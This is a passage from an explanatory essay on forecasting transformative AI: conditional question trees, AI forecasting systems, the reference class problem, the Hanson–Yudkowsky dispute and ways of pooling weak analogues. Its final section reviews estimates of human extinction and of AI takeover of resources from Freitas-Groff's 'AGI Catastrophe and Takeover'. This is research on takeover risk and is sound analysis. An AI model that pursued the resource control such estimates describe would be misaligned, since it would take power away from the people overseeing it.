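In each row, the two possible forecasts average 30 per cent when weighted by their probabilities. A "yes" on the growth question would change the forecast dramatically, but the question will almost certainly resolve "no" and change it very little. The software question has a 60 per cent chance of moving the forecast by 8 points and a 40 per cent chance of moving it by 12, for an average of 9.6 points.

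Even the answer to the better question would leave most of the uncertainty about 2050. Before that question resolves, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on the 2050 question. Knowing the answer would lower the expected score to 0.20. A "yes" is only 1.4 times as likely if AI transforms the economy by 2050 as if it doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Their views were so far apart that one answer can't close much of the gap. An event that raised the sceptics' estimate eightfold, to about 1 per cent, would still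 leave it at a twentieth of the concerned group's.

Trees produce a scored record, and they stop people from deciding afterwards that an awkward result was irrelevant. However, only the early questions get scored. The forecaster above may be right that AI will manage long software projects but wrong that this raises the chance of an economic transformation to 38 per cent, and nobody will discover the error before 2050.

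### AI forecasters

Filling in a large tree is tedious for people, because ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 combinations of answers. An AI forecaster could work through them at little expense. Such systems are usually language models inside a program that has them search for evidence, compare arguments and give a probability.

In mid-2026 the best AI forecasters were close to the best human ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that ordinary models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd in May. After allowing for later progress and specialised software, it estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for professional forecasters. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters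 gave a 15 per cent chance that an AI would win the summer Cup and a 95 per cent chance that one would win before 2030.

A later post on Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, citing the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasts. A single Cup is too small a sample to establish this, as were the 38 questions in 2022. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's system had fallen to about 40th, and only two of the spring's ten best humans were still in the top ten. But AI forecasters have done well on separate tests, so people are probably no longer clearly ahead on questions of this kind.

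Accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. Astral Codex Ten asked one AI forecaster for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7 per cent after five minutes and $8 of computing. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement shows that the systems can cheaply reproduce a good forecaster's reasoning, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

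When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems in about 2025, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind a tree needs, than on ordinary ones. Forecasting researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a decision would have. More accidents might follow a pause in AI training because the pause was a response to alarming accidents, not because pausing is dangerous. To test whether AI forecasters can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the true probabilities with and without the change.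 Because a game has fixed rules, success would be stronger evidence that a system understands causal questions than that it understands governments.

AI forecasters have made the same errors about AI as people have. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. If mathematicians accept the proof, this will be another underestimate. One explanation is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works well on most subjects but may work badly on AI. An AI forecaster that learned this habit would have the same weakness when forecasting for 2050. According to the researchers, telling it to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because it raises its probabilities on every AI question without working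 out what would follow from faster progress.

The ideal experiment for long horizons would ask an AI with no knowledge of events after 1950 to forecast what came next. It could answer thousands of questions about 1975 and 2000, and researchers could score the answers immediately. They would need enough old text to train a capable model and would have to exclude every later document, since even one encyclopedia entry could give away the answers. They would also have to write the questions without favouring events that are famous only because they happened. If the experiment worked, it would provide the first large body of evidence on forecasts 25 or 50 years ahead, but that evidence would come from decades in which people did nearly all the research.

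## What should forecasters do when the historical analogues are weak?

Without a scored record on distant questions, forecasters fall back on historical classes, which all fit AGI loosely and give very different probabilities.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In 1876 the logician John Venn pointed out that any event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Suppose 70 per cent of Englishmen of fifty live that long, but only 20 per cent of consumptives do. Smith belongs to both groups, so an insurer's estimate depends on which group's survival rate the insurer uses.

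### One case, many classes

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith that would be consumptive Englishmen of fifty, if there are enough data on them. If there aren't, Reichenbach thought no formula could settle which of the two wider classes to use, and the insurer could only collect data on people in both.

American courts faced this problem in the 1990s, after Charles Shonubi was caught bringing heroin through a New York airport. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when he wasn't caught. Prosecutors estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But smugglers who get through seven times may carry more or less than those who are caught right away. Courts debated the estimate in five cases.

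One proposed solution is to define the reference class by the features that affect the outcome, and to include every past case that shares all of them. This works for house prices, where a forecaster can match houses on the number of bathrooms and ignore the owner's eye colour. It leaves no cases for AGI, because no past technology could do most cognitive work or help to improve itself. Forecasters have to drop some of these features to get any cases, and the base rate depends on which ones they drop. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for a lender who makes thousands of predictions and can check them against results, but not for a single prediction about AGI.

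*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that Bayesians need a reference class even though they treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Bayesians who accept any consistent set of beliefs never have to choose a class, but they also have no grounds for preferring a 1 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 to a 99 per cent chance. Those who think beliefs should match known frequencies must choose which frequencies to use. Hájek concludes that the problem affects every theory of probability that is informative enough to guide a decision.

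Hájek thinks half of the reference class problem can be dissolved. In his view, there is a probability that Smith survives given that he is English, and another given that he is consumptive, and no further fact about his "real" chance. Hájek concedes that the insurer still doesn't know which of the two to act on. Davidson's model of AI timelines illustrates this difficulty. Its formula is Bayesian throughout, but its answer still depends mostly on a starting rate that he chose by comparing classes.

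### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The longest argument about reference classes for AI is between Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled history as a series of growth modes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past situation is similar enough to give an outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson replied that a past situation can be a useful comparison without being nearly identical. He suggested a reference class of events that somebody predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. Forecasters could then check how many of those events happened and how long they took to come about.

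Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a count would show when he proposed it. He asked why the count should not cover all predictions about technology instead. He added that no list of the cases existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember those that suited their thesis. He thought the curriculum team's outside view had worked because the reference class was obvious and an expert already knew the results.

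Both had a point. Someone could compile Hanson's reference class properly by searching old sources under a written rule. But Hanson hadn't done this, so his class didn't provide a base rate.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It begins with Plato's argument that the living must come from the dead, because life and death are opposites, as waking and sleeping are, and waking comes from sleep. When Plato's opponent objects that death isn't much like sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. The opponent replies that a life might equally resemble a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. People who disagree about which comparison fits have no way to settle it, but if they disagree about how something works, they can at least look for a test.

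In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato gives the best reply, that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available. People who argue about mechanisms may also end up agreeing on a mistake. Yudkowsky ends the dialogue there, without an answer.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that the experiments behind the outside view involve people repeating much the same task. In one, students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually had. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. Forecasts about AI have no comparable series of past cases, so each side picks the reference class that suits it, which he calls "reference class tennis".

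| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it implies about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong commenter called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Dismiss it, because such beliefs have never come true |
| Hanson | Changes of growth mode | The economy may come to double every week or two |
| Yudkowsky, to show how the game is played | The origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence | Anyone who expects continuity will look far too cautious |

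Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that one of the candidate reference classes was obviously the right one. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and settle for weak predictions without numbers. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he describes himself as predicting a qualitative speed-up while Hanson extends a graph.

Hanson objected to the charge that he was trying to end the conversation, since he had spent years discussing Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. He sees inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He cares about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and he asked how well other people had done when they reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky wanted to drop all such labels, list the bare events, and ask how much the invention of farming implies about AI, which he thought was very little.

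Reference-class forecasting didn't produce agreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky even on simpler questions. On whether aliens would be peaceful, Hanson used past contact between societies as his reference class. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extend a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced.

Yudkowsky is right that the experiments provide no evidence about classes as loose as the ones in the table. But his alternative has a serious drawback. He predicts that some AI will "eventually" improve itself very fast, and a forecast without a date can't be scored. Hanson's outside views do give dates. In 2000 he found that the economic record weakly suggested a new growth mode within a century, yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he puts AI at least a century away and perhaps several. The two claims are compatible, because something other than AI could start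 the new mode, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

### What people call the outside view

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, thinks the phrase “outside view” has become so vague that people should stop using it. He lists what he had heard people call the outside view, including reference-class forecasting but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's biological anchors model appears on both this list and his list of inside views. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

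Kokotajlo objects that people trust the other methods because of evidence that doesn't support them. Suppose someone adds ten years to a forecast because people who work on AI are biased towards early dates. The adjustment may be justified, but its size is a guess, and experiments on base rates don't support a guess. Kokotajlo asks people to name the method they are using. He would call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy, which is a respectable method when labelled as one.

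The fifth is based on remembered conversations, not a count, though the list is convincing. Critics who later reviewed the post mostly objected to the remedy. One found the distinction useful and pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody bans those words. This reviewer would only ask people to pause and say what they mean. Kokotajlo called that sensible but kept his stronger version. Another reviewer agreed that the label had made Hanson's growth model look better than it was, but kept using both terms to distinguish pattern-based from mechanism-based reasoning.

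Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, worried that people would start saying "reference class" instead. He proposed that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Another commenter replied that this is a matter of degree, because even someone predicting their Christmas shopping from past years has to decide which years count.

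The test also has a loophole, because a class will always pass if its members differ enough from one another. Animal brains, farming and industry are arguably as different from one another as any of them is from AI, so AI could qualify for the class that Yudkowsky rejects. A forecaster should also check whether the class has enough members and whether their outcomes were similar. The rail projects in the British transport data meet both conditions, while the growth modes fail at least the first.

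### Who has to prove what

Some people think that a claim as dramatic as transformative AI arriving this century needs extraordinary support. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out how much. He suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, it usually belongs to a simple class that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder who says his start-up will be the next Google belongs to a very large group of founders who have said the same, nearly all of whom were wrong. The group's success rate gives a starting probability, and the founder needs enough evidence to overcome it.

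In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also saw a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in history. The last column below uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be to move from each starting point to his figure.

| Starting point | Starting probability | Karnofsky's figure | Likelihood ratio needed |
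|---|---|---|---|
| This is one of tens of millions of centuries, any of which could be the most important | Below 1 in 10 million | 15% | Above 1.8 million |
| A lasting galactic civilisation begins at some point in the next 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 180 |
| Davidson's prior for AGI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| Davidson's prior for AGI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Davidson's prior for AGI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |

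Karnofsky moves from the first row to the second by arguing that this century can't be a random draw. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, people alive now are among the very first, and for most of human history there were few people and hardly any new technology. That is reasonable, but it is also an argument about which class to use. The burden of proof ranges from almost nothing to nearly two million to one, so anyone who says "the burden is on you" has already taken a side in the reference class problem. (The first two rows concern a different claim from the others, which accounts for some of the range.)

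He takes the objection from economic growth more seriously. Growth in the richest economies isn't speeding up, which makes him sceptical, particularly of dates up to 2036. He is less impressed by very general objections, such as the point that most people who believe their cause is the most important in the world are mistaken. He says that somebody may really live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any habit of thought that would reliably make that person deny it.

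This last argument is weaker than it looks. A habit that is wrong in one century and right in thousands is good for getting probabilities right, as Kahneman and Tversky said of publishers who hardly ever predict a bestseller. If missing the one exception would be a disaster, that is a reason to prepare for it without raising its low probability.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a reference class that leaves the burden of proof with those who predict sudden change. They call AI a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, both of which had major effects. Their main analogy is the slow electrification of factories. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly in fields like medicine where errors are dangerous. They also compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Many workers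 who lost physical tasks to those machines went on to operate them, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people to spend more time supervising AI.

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argued that AI was already spreading faster than this because doctors, lawyers and programmers could use it without waiting for their employers. A more basic objection is that AI may be able to do some of the reorganising that has always slowed new technologies down, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign factories. AI also already contributes to research on its own successors.

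Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class works well for the spread of AI through ordinary firms, where prominent forecasters have repeatedly expected change too soon. It is much weaker evidence about capability, because we can infer little from electrification about how soon a machine will do a scientist's work. The comparison with machine operators also holds only if people can check what AI systems are doing, as they always could with a loom. Narayanan and Kapoor offer "normal technology" partly as a recommendation for how to treat AI, so a reader can accept their policies without accepting their forecast.

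### How a weak class misleads

A handful of precedents is consistent with a wide range of base rates. Suppose a forecaster finds eight precedents, none of which succeeded. If the true success rate were 31 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing eight failures, so the forecaster can't rule out a rate of nearly one in three.

Small reference classes also make it easy to choose one that fits a conclusion. If there are ten plausible classes of eight independent cases each, and the true rate in every class is 10 per cent, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one class has no successes and an 87 per cent chance that at least one has a success rate of 25 per cent or more. A sceptic and an enthusiast could each find a class that supports their view while reporting every case accurately.

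A reference class can also be large and carefully compiled but drawn from conditions that no longer hold, like the record of mathematical conjectures. Most of the centuries in Karnofsky's first row had no computers and little science.

Forecasts from weak analogues can also be falsely precise, as with Hanson's estimate that a new growth mode would double the economy every week or two. The figures that Yudkowsky quotes from him put the doubling times of successive modes at 34 million years, 230,000 years, 860 years and 15 years, so each new mode was between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Another step of that size would give a doubling time of three to fourteen weeks. Hanson's figure is shorter because his model assumed that industrial growth had not finished speeding up. The historical figures support his general conclusion that a new mode would be extremely fast, but not his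 specific estimate of a week or two.

### Rules for working with weak classes

The usual advice is to fix the reference class in advance, which prevents forecasters from choosing a class to fit their conclusion only if someone can hold them to it. British guidance had fixed the class for the Edinburgh tram, but the project team argued successfully against using it. AI forecasting is also difficult because everyone already knows how the famous cases ended, so a forecaster can write a rule today that selects cases supporting a preferred conclusion. It helps if someone who doesn't know what the forecast is for compiles the cases. Green and Armstrong did something similar when they had an administrator, rather than the experts, turn analogies into forecasts.

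Using several reference classes is better than defending one, but the forecast then depends on how the forecaster combines them. Suppose three classes give a milestone a 2, 10 and 40 per cent chance by 2035. The average of these probabilities is 17 per cent. The corresponding odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.115, which gives a probability of about 10 per cent.

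Weak classes are usually rivals, like the models that Epoch AI averaged, so the average is normally the better choice here too.

The average is also less sensitive to very small numbers. If the lowest estimate were 0.02 per cent instead of 2, the average would fall only from 17.3 to 16.7 per cent, while the geometric mean would fall from 10 to 2.4. Using the geometric mean therefore requires distinguishing 2 per cent from 0.02, which forecasters can't do from a loose analogy. But the average is more sensitive to high estimates. Raising the top estimate from 40 to 80 per cent takes the average to 31 per cent and the geometric mean only to 17, so one reference class with an inflated estimate can dominate the average.

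The forecaster should publish the estimate from each reference class along with the combined forecast. Readers who see "17 per cent, from classes that give 2, 10 and 40" can tell where they disagree, which they can't do from the 17 per cent alone.

All three classes may be wrong, so some probability should go to "none of these fits". If that has a weight of u, and the milestone has a probability of q when none of the classes applies, then

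forecast = (1 − u) × pooled estimate + u × q

Suppose u is 20 per cent. With q at 5 per cent the forecast is 15 per cent, and with q at 60 per cent it is 26 per cent. The reserve lowers the forecast only if q is below the pooled estimate, so "unprecedented" doesn't have to mean "unlikely", though people often treat the two as the same. A forecaster could abuse the method by picking a q that produces the answer they wanted. They should therefore justify the choice of q, for example with a model based on current trends in AI, and check that the same trends haven't already influenced the choice of classes.

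The last rule is to let the estimate change quickly when evidence arrives, which using several classes makes possible. In the earlier example, with three equally weighted classes and no reserve, suppose that the probability of AI completing month-long software projects by 2028 is 10 per cent under the first class, 30 per cent under the second and 80 per cent under the third. If it happens, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 8, 25 and 67 per cent, and the forecast for 2035 rises from 17 to 29 per cent. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 9 per cent. These figures hold the estimate within each class fixed, though the same news might change those estimates too. A forecaster who had relied only on the first class would remain at 2 per cent in both cases.

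News that all three classes predicted equally well should leave the weights where they were, however much attention it gets.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

The most thorough attempt to pool weak reference classes concerns what happens after AGI arrives. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects classes for human extinction and for the share of human resources that superhuman AI would control. These are his estimates for extinction within fifty years. Each class contains several estimates, so he calculates both kinds of mean within each class.

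| Reference class | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 0 to 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.065% | almost 0 to 59% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0 to 0.06% |
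| **All classes, with his weights** | **3.75%** | **0.032%** | |

The two overall figures come from the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100. For the first ten years they are 1.04 and 0.0071 per cent, a factor of nearly 150. At the higher figure the danger seems to deserve a great deal of attention, while at the lower it seems remote.

Much of the gap comes from tiny estimates. If we treat each class's average as its only estimate and weight the five classes equally, the arithmetic mean is 2.6 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.48 per cent. Leaving out the class of known threats raises these to 3.2 and 1.5 per cent, so including it cuts the geometric mean by two-thirds. Freitas-Groff has doubts about this class because an AI might have goals, unlike an asteroid, but he still gives it the second-largest weight.

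The largest weight goes to the comparison with other species, which is the one people most often make informally. It contains many estimates but relies heavily on a single event, the spread of humans. About half of all species of very large animals died out after people arrived. Freitas-Groff notes that the other great apes have caused no extinctions that he knows of, so he also divides this figure by eight, the number of great ape species, and gets 6.3 per cent. Dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent. This is Venn's problem again, since the estimate varies by a factor of 450 depending on whether the newcomer is classed as a human, an ape or a primate. Freitas-Groff also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's objection that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

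No invention has yet caused human extinction, so an estimate based on the class of threatening inventions depends on a starting assumption and the number of inventions in the class. Under one such assumption, after n inventions that did not cause extinction, the probability that the next one will is 0.5 / (n + 1). A forecaster who counts nine past inventions as threatening gets 5 per cent, and one who counts ninety-nine gets 0.5 per cent.

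Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis informative but doesn't think it invalidates the exercise. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In this case, the more someone trusts the comparison with other species, the more worried they should be. This is a reasonable defence of the tables but a weaker defence of the overall means. He presents the work as a rough start to a discussion and invites readers to change his weights.

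His figures for control over resources need more caution. He reports that AI would control an average of 16 to 26 per cent of resources within fifty years, far above the risk of extinction. The upper figure is a geometric mean of 25.8 per cent, but his geometric mean for the whole of the future is only 3.3 per cent. In one of the classes behind the 25.8 per cent, the power of governments and companies, no estimate is above 50 per cent, yet the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean, which can't happen if both use the same weights. The upper figure is probably a calculation error, which readers can find only because he published the results for every class.
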